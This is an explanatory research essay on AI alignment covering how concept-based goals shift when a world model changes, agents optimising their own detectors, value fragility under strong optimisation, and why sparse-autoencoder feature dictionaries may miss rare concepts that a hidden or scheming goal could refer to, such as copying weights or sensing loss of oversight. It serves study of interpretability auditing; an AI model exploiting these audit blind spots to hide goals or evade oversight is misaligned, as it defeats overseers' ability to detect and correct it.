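In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best map sends the new right-hand cell to the old right-hand cell, so the agent values the five cells at 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, as most people would expect.

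The map splits the middle cell almost evenly, assigning it to the old second cell with probability 0.503 and to the old third cell with probability 0.496. If the agent's goal had been to stand in the old second cell, the translated values would be 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0, so the agent would value the middle cell about half as much as the new second cell. Both corridors are symmetrical, so their structure gives no reason to favor either side. The slight lean probably comes from the search, which found several different local optima. De Blanc reported the best result of ten runs.

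De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it would take too much computation for large models. The arbitrary choice that most affects what a pointer refers to is matching predictions. A carbon-14 diamond sparkles and cuts glass just as the old model predicts, so φ would probably map it to diamond. But φ would probably do the same for any imitation that passed the tests represented in the old model. A rule that prioritized what stones are made of would turn the same pointer into a different goal.

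A trained network needn't follow any such rule. Gradient descent changes both the world model and the connections that read from it, and no step checks whether the goal still means the same thing. For example, ordinary fine-tuning replaced most of CLIP's old features. A pointer that kept its old direction through such a change could then refer to something unrelated, or to nothing.

### Variables that exist only in someone's model

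A translation depends on counterparts, and John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that human values may refer to things that have none. People's world models consist largely of latent variables, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, which people infer rather than observe. Human values mostly concern these variables, not the light and sound that reach the senses. For example, someone can want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, even if they will never find out whether the friend is.

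Someone can also want ghosts to be happy. They want this to be true, not just to believe it, but if there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what would make it true. An AI system that wants to help this person could adopt their world model, but then its predictions would be less accurate. If it keeps its own model, it may have nothing that corresponds to a ghost. The diamond agent would face the same problem if it worked for a collector who believed diamonds bring luck and wanted the luckiest ones.

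This is a particular problem for description pointers such as "whatever this person wants". The network has to find the person in its own world model and then find counterparts for the things in the person's model. Even if it understood the collector's beliefs perfectly, "the luckiest diamond" could correspond to the one the collector considers luckiest, the one whose past owners did best, or no diamond at all.

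### Twin Earth

A concept can also have a counterpart in the world even if nothing in the network shows what it is. In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, which looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical structure. In a passage reprinted in *The Pragmatism Reader*, Putnam sets the example in 1750, when nobody on either planet knows this chemistry. Oscar₁ on Earth and Oscar₂ on Twin Earth have exactly the same thoughts and feelings, but Putnam holds that Oscar₁'s word "water" refers to H₂O and Oscar₂'s to XYZ.

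Suppose two networks have identical weights, but one learned its concept of diamond on Earth and the other on a planet whose brilliant stones contain no carbon. If Putnam is right, their pointers to diamond refer to different substances. An auditor couldn't discover this from the weights alone and would also have to know where each network learned the concept.

To predict what a network will do, it may be more useful to ask how it would react to the other planet's stones once someone explained the chemistry. It should reject them if it treats diamond as "the same stuff as the samples I learned from", and accept them if it treats diamond as "anything that looks and behaves like this". Unlike the reference itself, this disposition depends on the weights, so researchers could test for it.

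People don't always give priority to hidden structure when they decide what a word refers to. The Chinese had used their word for jade for the mineral nephrite when they came across jadeite, which was similar but had a different microstructure. After a period of debate, they decided to call both minerals jade, according to *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, Metapsychology's review of a book by the philosopher Joseph LaPorte. On LaPorte's account, reserving the word for nephrite would have been just as legitimate. LaPorte's (2009) *Chemical Kind Term Reference and the Discovery of Essence* rejects the familiar view that scientists simply discover the essences of kinds that people had already named. If he is right, the diamond agent's old concept may have contained no answer about carbon-14 for interpretability work to find.

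### The diamond or the detector

An agent could also pursue the state of its own detector instead of the thing the detector detects. Soares discusses an early proposal to train a system to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, and then have a more powerful system maximise whatever the recogniser counts as happiness. He expects that the more powerful system would mostly build huge numbers of cheap animatronic figures that set off the recogniser.

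Pointing to a concept in a world model doesn't automatically prevent this. Suppose the diamond agent considers sticking a photograph of diamonds over its camera. If it predicts the resulting state of the world and applies its diamond concept to that prediction, the plan scores zero, because the agent knows the photograph isn't a diamond. But if it scores the plan by how active it predicts its own diamond concept will be afterwards, the plan scores very well.

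Both versions of the agent use the same concept, and both would collect real diamonds as long as that was the easiest way to see diamonds. A feature dictionary could list "diamond" for both. To tell them apart, an experimenter could offer each version a plan that the agent knows will fool it later.

### Concepts under strong optimisation

A capable agent looks for the outcomes that score highest, and these may be very unlike anything in its training. If "as much diamond as possible" means the largest number of diamonds, the best outcome might be a cloud of microscopic crystals. Soares makes the same point about maximising the number of happy-looking human figures. The smallest figures allow the highest count, and the goal doesn't specify their size or moral worth.

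Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, use a simple model to show that very few mistakes are enough to cause trouble. In the model, the world has N possible states, and people and the agent each give every state a value from 0 to 1. Their values differ on at most a fraction β of the states. Cross and colleagues call the agent's values catastrophic if unlimited optimisation always drives expected human value down to its lowest possible level. When people consider no state perfect and don't value all states equally, catastrophic values can exist whenever β is at least 1/N. One mistake is enough because the agent could give the worst state a value of 1, higher than it gives any other state. With a million states, a concept that was right about 999,999 of them could still be catastrophic.

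One example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. The switches have four possible settings, which people value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. The last setting makes the trains crash. The agent agrees about the first three but gives the crash a value of 1. One way to model optimisation is to make each setting's probability proportional to e^(k × agent's value), where k is the agent's optimising power. When k is 0, all settings are equally likely and the average human value is 0.5. The average falls to about 0.26 when k is 10 and to 0.006 when k is 50, where the trains crash more than 99% of the time.

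The theorem shows that such mistakes are possible, but not that learned concepts contain them. Catastrophic values also require more mistakes if people would be equally happy with many outcomes. If people assign at least three different values to states and consider m states perfect, the agent must make at least m + 1 mistakes, because it has to undervalue every perfect state and overvalue the worst one. With 1,000 perfect states in a million, it would have to misvalue at least 1,001 states, or about 0.1% of the total.

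Weaker optimisation also helps. Cross and colleagues mention quantilizers, agents that choose at random from the top-rated fraction of their options instead of always taking the highest-rated one. An agent choosing from the top 1% of a million outcomes would pick a single overrated outcome only once in 10,000 choices on average.

This makes a concept's label less informative about a goal. Two networks could each have a feature that responds to ordinary pictures and descriptions of diamonds, and researchers would reasonably label both features "diamond". But the strange outcomes that would score highest might differ between the networks, and a powerful agent would try to bring those outcomes about.

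### How far better world models help

The optimistic reply is that a goal defined through a world model improves as the model does. *Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) relies on a similar idea. It proposes inferring a person's goals from an AI system's model of that person, and suggests that the inference will get better as the model does. It also raises the concern that a world model with very unfamiliar concepts could bias the inference towards strange goals. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong describes gains in capability as changes to the world model, and discusses the possibility that goals will carry over less easily than abilities.

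The reply works well for mistakes of fact. An agent that takes diamond to be a form of carbon will stop collecting zirconia once it learns what zirconia is. But if an agent's goal is to activate its own detector, a better world model will only make it better at fooling the detector. And an agent can know everything about carbon-14 without having any reason to count diamonds made of it or exclude them.

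There is also a mathematical argument that some concepts should survive a change of world model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different latent variables. They ask when one agent's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the other's. The variable has to satisfy two conditions:

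- **Mediation:** given the variable, neither part of the world provides any further information about the other.
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to determine the variable.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately satisfies two conditions. We can work it out from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, learning the detailed state of one chunk gives us almost no information about a distant one. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a variable satisfying both conditions for two parts of a system can be worked out from any latent variable that fully explains the connection between those parts. They also prove that this is guaranteed only for variables that satisfy both conditions.

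Under this theorem, a far more capable agent would probably still have some equivalent of our concept of diamond. If we cut a stone in half, either half reveals that the stone is carbon with a certain crystal structure, and this explains much of what the halves have in common. But which variable qualifies depends on which observations we include. Chemical tests alone show that both halves are carbon, while weighing the atoms also shows that they share a mix of isotopes. An agent that knows the isotopes can still work out which stones are carbon, so it has both concepts available. The theorem doesn't determine which one its goal will use.

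Wentworth and Lorell also note that such variables don't always exist. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, an essay from June 2026, criticizes work on the theory for returning repeatedly to gases, dogs and biased coins while very rarely discussing concepts like friendship or loyalty. A commenter on the essay proposes honesty as a test case and asks whether someone who sets a poisoned ant trap is being dishonest. The commenter thinks not, because we don't regard ants as agents we communicate with, and worries that a superintelligent AI might see people the same way. Such a system could have honesty as its goal and understand people very well without thinking that honesty applied to them.

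## Whether a feature dictionary lists all of a network's concepts

Ruling out rival goals by searching a network's concepts requires a list of those concepts. Most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, so researchers extract a list of features from the activations instead, usually with a sparse autoencoder. The argument from concepts to goals requires this list to be complete and assumes that there is one definite list to find.

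### How a network fits many features into few neurons

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied a likely reason why neurons are hard to label. A layer can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature has its own direction in the activations and the directions overlap slightly. They call this superposition.

Two neurons have room for only two feature directions at right angles, but five fit if they are spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. Suppose feature 1 is active with a strength of 1. A later layer reads each feature by measuring how far the activations extend in its direction. The reading is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 (the cosine of 72°) for its two neighbours, and −0.81 for the other two. If the layer subtracts 0.31 from every reading and sets negative results to zero, only feature 1 still has a nonzero reading, 0.69.

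The trick fails when the wrong features are active together. If features 1 and 3 are both active, they partly cancel, so each has a reading of 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them, has a reading of 0.62. The same correction then removes features 1 and 3 and makes feature 2 seem active when it isn't. But such mistakes do little harm if features are rarely active. If each feature is active on one input in a thousand, independently of the others, any given pair is active together on only one input in a million.

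Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress made-up features into a narrow layer and then reconstruct them. When the features were active all the time, the networks kept the most important ones, one per dimension, and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks stored extra ones in overlapping directions. This would also be useful in a language model, which has information about many things that come up less than once in a million words.

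### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network that tries to recover these overlapping directions from recorded activations. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the version they trained on the Qwen3 language models. Its first half, the encoder, turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths f:

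f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The function σ sets every value below a threshold to zero. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activations from the feature strengths:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and together the columns make up the feature dictionary. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the second adds a penalty of λ for every feature used. Some versions penalize the total strength of the features instead. TopK versions have no penalty and keep only the k strongest features.

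Suppose a layer has two neurons and its dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions as its weights, with a threshold of 1.8 and no b terms. If the recorded activations are (1.2, 1.6), the three readings are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. Only the third passes the threshold, so f is (0, 0, 2), and the decoder reproduces the activations exactly: 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). With λ at 0.1, the loss is 0.1. The first two features together could also reproduce the activations exactly, but the loss would be 0.2, so minimizing the loss favors the single feature.

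This small autoencoder also makes errors when features are active at the same time. If the first two features are both active with strength 2, the activations are (2, 2) and the readings are 2, 2 and 2.8. All three features pass the threshold, so the reconstruction is (3.68, 4.24) instead of (2, 2).

This training produces features without assigned meanings. Researchers, or language models they use, then label a feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly.

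### The proposal to enumerate every feature

Elhage and colleagues cared about superposition because they wanted a way to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. Tests alone can't provide that confidence. But if all of a network's computation runs through its features, someone with a full list of them could make claims about everything the network might do, including things nobody had thought to test.

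Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, describes a complete set of features as "a hook to enumerate over" and gives "a model will never lie" as an example of a claim he would like to support. He calls the idea vague and highly speculative, and says it would need solutions to superposition and to the size of modern models.

The simplest such claim would be that a network has no feature for deception. Elhage and colleagues don't expect to make it often, because a network has to represent deception to model a world in which people deceive. They suggest subtler claims, such as that no deception feature takes part in certain computations.

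Finding a feature for power in a dictionary doesn't show that the network pursues power, since it also needs the concept to process news articles. A dictionary is more useful for ruling goals out, because a goal can't point to a concept the network lacks. But this works only if the dictionary covers the network's concepts well.

### How much of a network the dictionaries cover

In 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted a dictionary from a language model with a single layer. Seven months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did the same for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained dictionaries of three sizes and counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens:

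| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. The dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so their reconstructions missed up to 35% of it.

Templeton and colleagues also searched their feature dictionaries for particular concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London when asked, and could name dozens of streets in many of them, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

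Whether a concept had a feature depended closely on how often the concept appeared in text. The researchers looked for features for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each concept appeared in a sample of text similar to the dictionaries' training data. Common elements almost always had a feature and rare ones mostly didn't. In each dictionary, the chance that a concept had a feature passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features. With 12 million live features, that is a little less than once in 12 million words. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features.

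Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably "orders of magnitude short" of a full list of features, even for the one layer they studied. They estimated that finding all the features in every layer with their methods would take much more computation than training the model. They also could not tell when a list was complete.

Later dictionaries often report much better figures, but these can be misleading. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, point to a few neurons in many language models that take enormous values, often regardless of the input. Because of them, most of the variance can lie along a single direction. A dictionary that reproduces this one direction gets a high score even if it does poorly on everything else. If the direction accounts for a share w of the variance, then

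share missed elsewhere ≈ share missed overall / (1 − w)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the dominant direction's share of the variance, w, was about 99.9%. The dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. Across the models that Delisle and Tan tested, ordinary dictionaries missed between 12% and 33% of this remaining variance. Removing the dominant direction before training cut the missed share by about a third for Qwen, to roughly 22%, but by less than 5% for the other models. These dictionaries were small, with four times as many features as the layer had dimensions, so larger ones might well do better.

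Some of what a feature dictionary leaves out has structure and matters to the model. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) trained a dictionary of 50,000 features on a model with 3 billion parameters, and it explained 86.4% of the variance in the model's activations. A second network, given only the strengths of the active features, could predict enough of the remaining error to reduce it by 23%. Replacing the model's real activations with the dictionary's reconstructions disturbed its predictions about three times as much as random errors of the same size.

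### Why a rare concept is the likeliest to be missing

A dictionary has a limited number of entries, and training assigns them to the features that reduce the loss most. If a feature of strength s is active on a fraction p of inputs, leaving it out adds roughly p × s² to the average error. For a strength of 2, that is 0.004 if the feature is active on one token in a thousand, and 0.000000004 if it is active on one in a billion. Leaving out the first feature therefore adds a million times more error, however important the second may be to the network. In a billion tokens of training data, the second feature might be active only once.

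A hidden goal could refer to a common concept or a rare one. Any large dictionary should contain a common concept such as gold coins, but it might miss one that almost never comes up, such as a particular way of copying the network's weights to another computer. The evidence that would lead a network to stop behaving well, for example a sign that nobody can modify it any more, might be just as rare. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on ordinary text, without any conversations in the format that Claude uses with its users, so concepts that matter mainly to a model acting as an assistant would have had less chance to appear.

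The definition of a dead feature makes this worse. If a concept appears once in 100 million tokens, a working entry for it has about a 90% chance of never being active in a sample of 10 million tokens. It would then count as dead, along with entries that do nothing.

A feature dictionary can also omit a concept that is active at the same strength on every input. Such a concept adds the same vector to every set of activations, so the decoder can supply that vector through its constant term b_dec without using a dictionary entry. An auditor who examined only the dictionary entries would miss the concept.

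Researchers can make a dictionary more likely to include a concept by training it on more text about that concept. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey from 2026, treats poor coverage in the training data and the design of the autoencoder as separate sources of failure. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), dictionaries trained on a single subject area consistently explained about 15–20% more variance than general-purpose dictionaries for the same Gemma models. Choosing data this way helps an auditor who already suspects that a particular concept is present, but nobody can deliberately collect text about the concepts they haven't thought of, which the dictionary was supposed to reveal.

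A feature dictionary may also combine concepts that always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always coincide in the recorded activations, no method based only on reconstruction can reliably separate them. Rival goals often involve such pairs. For example, a dictionary trained on activations from CoinRun's training levels might have a single entry for the coin and the right-hand end of the level. Recording the agent in levels where the coin has moved would separate the two, but this approach again works only for rival goals that someone has already thought of.

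Even a large enough dictionary might not recover every feature. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, show that a simplified autoencoder generally fails to recover all the true features, even when it has at least as many entries as there are features. In one of their examples, two neurons store three features with strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second and third features point in opposite directions along the same neuron, so they mostly cancel, and the neurons hold 0.5 and 0.2. The autoencoder then recovers strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which understates the second feature and misses the third.

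Cui and colleagues also prove that recovery succeeds if features are so rare that hardly any two are active together. Real networks seem far from this, since Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries used up to 300 features per token. However, the simplified autoencoder lacks the thresholds and constant terms that help real ones filter out interference. The general theory requires, among other things, that the directions in a dictionary not be too similar. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says it is poorly understood whether sparse autoencoders learn dictionaries that qualify.

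A concept can be present in the reconstruction even if the dictionary has no single entry for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that entries for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City. An auditor could still find a goal that refers to New York City, but would have to search combinations of entries as well as single ones.

### Whether there is one list to find

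All this assumes that a network has a definite set of features and that larger dictionaries find more of them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, note that people who hope to list every feature seem to assume there is a single, objective way to divide a network into features.

There is now a lot of evidence, including the steering experiments on personas, that networks represent many concepts as directions. The strong feature hypothesis is the much broader claim that everything a network computes with is a direction that stands for some concept people can understand. If that were true, a large enough catalogue of these directions would describe the network completely. But finding many examples of such directions is little evidence that everything in the network works this way.

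One reason for doubt is that it is unclear what counts as a single concept. "Dog" could be one concept or a collection of breeds. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes using three features for colour and three for shape. A larger dictionary could instead learn nine features, one for each combination, such as "red triangle". It would have more entries but describe the network less accurately. At the extreme, a dictionary could have one entry for every recorded set of activations, which would reconstruct them perfectly but explain nothing. Better reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that a dictionary is approaching the true list.

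Some of what a network computes may also have no counterpart in its inputs or outputs. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, which would be hard to label from the input and output text alone. If a goal referred to an internal quantity like this, the auditor might not recognise the right entry even if the dictionary contained it.

A network may also have knowledge that it doesn't represent. A chess program could always move its knights legally because of how its parts interact, even though no part represents the rule. No list of the program's features would include the rule, and a list of the maze-solving network's features might similarly miss its habit of moving up and to the right.

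### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

Even if every concept has a direction, the concepts may not fit into one dictionary. For example, a network might represent a thousand animals in a space of only 50 dimensions, which correspond to attributes such as size, furriness and tail length. "Elephant" would be one direction in this space, with a high value for size, a very low value for furriness and so on.

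Some parts of the network look up facts about particular animals, so they read the elephant direction. Others read attributes. For example, one that predicts allergies might read furriness, and one that deals with houses might read size. The network uses the directions for all 1,050 concepts. But when the network represents an elephant, we can write its activations either as one unit of "elephant" or as a mixture of attributes. If we list both at full strength, they add up to twice the actual activations. If we halve them, the total is right, but none of the strengths match the values the network reads.

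A sparse autoencoder would probably learn a feature for each animal, since the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for 50. Its dictionary could then have a thousand entries and none for size, even though a goal could refer to size as easily as to elephants.

One objection is that the attributes are the real list, and "elephant" is only a name for a common mixture of them. This network couldn't distinguish an elephant from a rabbit that had exactly the same attributes. But parts of the network respond specifically to the elephant mixture, and a description of those parts using only attributes would show 50 connections instead of a simple lookup. Another possible objection is that an auditor doesn't need a dictionary that reconstructs the activations, only a list of all 1,050 directions. That seems right, but sparse autoencoders find features by reconstructing activations,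 so the auditor would need another method, perhaps one that starts from what each part of the network responds to.

The example is imaginary and doesn't show that language models work this way. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers a related possibility, that some features take up several dimensions instead of lying along one line. The worry is that new entries in a growing dictionary would cover such a feature in ever finer pieces instead of capturing rare features.

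### Different runs, different features

If a network had a single list of concepts and sparse autoencoders found it, repeating the training should give roughly the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. They counted a feature as shared if it and its counterpart in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Only 30% of features were shared between dictionaries of 131,000 features from Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for smaller dictionaries from Pythia 160M, a much smaller model.

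Training more dictionaries reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these had clear meanings, so any single run misses concepts that another run finds. The features that fired least often were the least likely to recur, which fits the idea that rare concepts are the hardest to find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but not an exhaustive list of what the model uses.

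Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the exercise with 96 dictionaries of about 16,000 features from GPT-2. On average, a feature had a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. Most features reappeared nearly every time, and a smaller group almost never did. The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and removing them changed the model's predictions little. They mostly responded to things like punctuation and word fragments.

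Taken together, though, the unstable features covered much the same region of the activations in every run. Similarly, two surveyors can describe the same flat field with different axes, one using north and east and the other north-east and south-east. If a goal referred to something in such a region, every dictionary would cover the region, but perhaps none would have a feature pointing in the right direction.

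The features that matter most to a network's predictions seem to be reproducible, though one of Delisle and Tan's results looks like evidence against this. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in another run. The cause was again the dominant direction, which each run had represented with a different set of features. After they trained on activations without that direction, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models. Over whole dictionaries, the figure stayed between 44% and 68%.

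### Splitting and absorption

The features also change with the size of the dictionary. In Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary, one feature responded to San Francisco. The next dictionary had two such features and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. This is called feature splitting. If splitting continued without limit as dictionaries grew, no dictionary would be the final list.

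Feature absorption is harder to notice. Paulo and Belrose describe a dictionary with a general feature for words starting with L and a specific one for the word "lion". Both should be active on the word "lion". But training penalizes the autoencoder for each active feature, so it can reduce the penalty by building "starts with L" into the lion feature's direction and leaving the general feature off. The general feature then responds to words starting with L, except for "lion". If the same thing happened to a feature for deception, it might fail to activate on a kind of deception that had its own feature. An auditor who monitored only the general feature would miss that kind.

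He et al. saw possible signs of both effects in Qwen3-1.7B. For the outputs of its attention layers, a dictionary of 65,000 features recovered the model's performance less reliably than one of 16,000 with the same number of active features. They suggest the larger dictionary had split stable features into less consistent ones.

### The case for a single list

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that one true list could exist despite all this variation. They assume that a network builds its representations from a fixed set of M basic features, which they call atoms. They also assume that any input activates at most K atoms, and that the atoms' directions are distinct enough for the active ones to be read back from the activations.

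Their first theorem is that the list is unique under these conditions, in the following sense. Suppose the inputs include every combination of K atoms at many different strengths. Then no other dictionary of the same size can describe every input exactly with at most K features, and no dictionary of any size can do it with fewer than K. A smaller dictionary needs at least 2K features for some inputs. With a million atoms and at most 50 active at a time, a dictionary with even one entry fewer would sometimes need 100 or more features.

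Peng and colleagues compare this to designing a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day might coin one word for both. But to mention a tree alone, they would then need a second word to take away the pavement. Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" work better once the situations vary.

The theorem doesn't rule out the network with a thousand animals. If that network represents one animal at a time, the animals form an efficient dictionary with one active feature per input. The attributes form a smaller dictionary that needs up to 50 active features per input, which the theorem allows. So a network's activations can have a unique efficient description even if parts of the network also use other directions, and a goal could refer to one of those directions.

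The second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, explains why real dictionaries differ. A dictionary with room for only m features should recover the most common atoms in its training data first, provided that it uses a suitable number of features per input and no two atoms always occur together. An atom is certain to be recovered if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where pᵢ is how often the atom is active, T(m) is the combined frequency of all atoms that are rarer than the m-th most common one, and C is a constant. As dictionaries grow, they should therefore keep what they have and add rarer atoms.

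The guarantee is weak for rare concepts. Suppose the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, so that the tenth most common is a hundred times rarer than the first. The theorem then guarantees only that a dictionary of a million features contains the thousand most common atoms, up to a constant factor. In the researchers' simulations, dictionaries recovered many more. But even under the theory most favourable to a single list, the rarest concepts are found last.

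To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two models, one from Google and one built on Llama. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in every larger dictionary. When they trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of the directions matched. With a standard statistical method that doesn't look for sparse features, mostly 0% matched, and at most 15%.

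These results are consistent with Paulo and Belrose's 30% figure. A small dictionary holds mostly common features, and a larger one offers more candidates for each match. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder to match, and they too found that larger dictionaries overlapped less.

More surprisingly, the theory also predicts that a general feature that splits as dictionaries grow should come back once there is room for both it and the specific features. Peng and colleagues found cases of this. For example, the feature for words starting with "a" became less accurate in medium-sized dictionaries, where features for "ab" and "ap" covered some of those words instead, and then recovered in the largest ones. The dip disappeared when they allowed more features per input in the smaller dictionaries, so splitting may come largely from allowing too few. Their largest dictionary for the Google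 model contained families of general and specific features, such as food, potatoes and hash browns.

They also suggest that some entries don't last because small dictionaries may merge several atoms into one feature, which they call a molecule. One feature in a dictionary of 4,096 responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, while the largest dictionary had separate features for these. An auditor with the small dictionary could have mistaken the merged feature, a result of the dictionary's limited size, for a concept that the network uses.

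An important gap in the evidence is that both models were embedding models, which summarize a whole text as a single list of numbers, mainly so that a search engine can find similar texts. They don't choose actions and weren't trained by reinforcement learning to pursue tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* warns that dictionaries for such summaries belong to a different level of representation, because the summaries discard each word's position. An agent's activations change at every step and must carry plans and intermediate results as well as the topic of a text. Nobody has yet shown that dictionaries for agents converge on a common list of concepts in the same way.

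## How many goals can be built from a list of concepts

Even if researchers had a complete dictionary of the concepts a network represents, there would be more possible goals than entries, because a network can combine several concepts into one goal. The number of possible goals depends on the rules for combining concepts.

### A small grammar of goals

A grammar here is a set of rules for writing down goals. In a simple grammar, a goal consists of one or more concepts joined by connectives such as "and", "unless" and "more than", with a scope (the part of the world the goal covers) and a time span. For example, "gold coins, unless a person objects, in this level, until the level ends" has two concepts, one connective, a scope and a time span.

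Suppose there are 2²⁰ concepts, or about a million, and 16 connectives. Choosing a concept takes 20 bits and choosing a connective takes 4. If the time span and scope are fixed, the number of goals with n concepts is

2^(20n) × 2^(4(n−1)) = 2^(24n−4)

A computer that checked one goal per millisecond would need this long:

| Concepts in the goal | Number of goals | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
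| 1 | 2²⁰, about 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 2 | 2⁴⁴, about 18 trillion | 557 years |
| 3 | 2⁶⁸, about 3 × 10²⁰ | 9 billion years |

A million such computers could check the two-concept goals in about five hours, but the three-concept goals would still take them more than 9,000 years.

Allowing 16 time spans and 16 scopes would multiply every row by 256, so even the one-concept goals would take three days. An auditor couldn't safely leave out time span and scope. In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, Carlsmith mentions "get gold coins on the episode" as a goal that developers might intend and "get gold stuff over all time" as one that could motivate scheming. These goals use nearly the same concepts and differ mainly in time span.

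Some of these expressions mean the same thing, so the table overstates the number of different goals. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) describes enumerating every arithmetic program with one input and up to four operators. The number of programs grew far faster than the number of different functions they computed. Arithmetic has many ways to write the same function, such as x and (x + x) − x. Short goals made from unrelated concepts probably overlap less. "Coins and gems" means the same as "gems and coins", but removing one expression from every such pair would only halve the count.

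The grammar also leaves out numerical weights, which a network may well use. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, the change in behaviour looked more like a weighted mixture of features than a single feature. If a goal could be any mixture of ten features, each with one of eight weights, there would be about 2²⁰⁸ goals.

### Why a preference for simple goals doesn't remove the long ones

A simplicity prior gives each goal a starting probability that falls as its description gets longer. In the standard form, every extra bit halves a goal's weight. A particular two-concept goal takes 24 more bits than a particular one-concept goal, so it gets about 17 million times less weight. But there are also about 17 million times as many two-concept goals, so the two classes have the same total weight. The same is true of three-concept goals and longer ones, so an auditor can't use this prior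 to justify stopping after two or three concepts.

Equal weights can't continue for ever, because the total has to be 1. Something else must reduce the weight of the longer classes. One possibility is the cost of marking where a description ends. Suppose one extra bit after each concept indicates whether another follows. Goals with one, two and three concepts then take 21, 46 and 71 bits, and the classes have these weights:

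2²⁰ × 2⁻²¹ = 1/2

2⁴⁴ × 2⁻⁴⁶ = 1/4

2⁶⁸ × 2⁻⁷¹ = 1/8

Checking every one-concept goal would leave half of the total weight unchecked. Checking the two-concept goals as well would leave a quarter, and adding the three-concept goals would leave an eighth. To leave less than 1%, the auditor would have to check every goal with up to seven concepts, or about 2¹⁶⁴ goals.

Other penalties for length give very different answers. If the class of goals with n concepts had a weight of 1/(n(n+1)), goals with more than three concepts would have a quarter of the total weight, and goals with more than 99 would have 1%. If each bit reduced a goal's weight by a factor of 2^1.1 instead of 2, goals with more than three concepts would have only about 0.7%. With a factor of 2^0.9, each class would have about five times the weight of the one before, and the longest goals allowed would have most of the weight.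 All of these priors heavily favour any particular short goal over any particular long one. They differ only in how fast the weight of a whole class changes with length, which we can't determine by counting goals.

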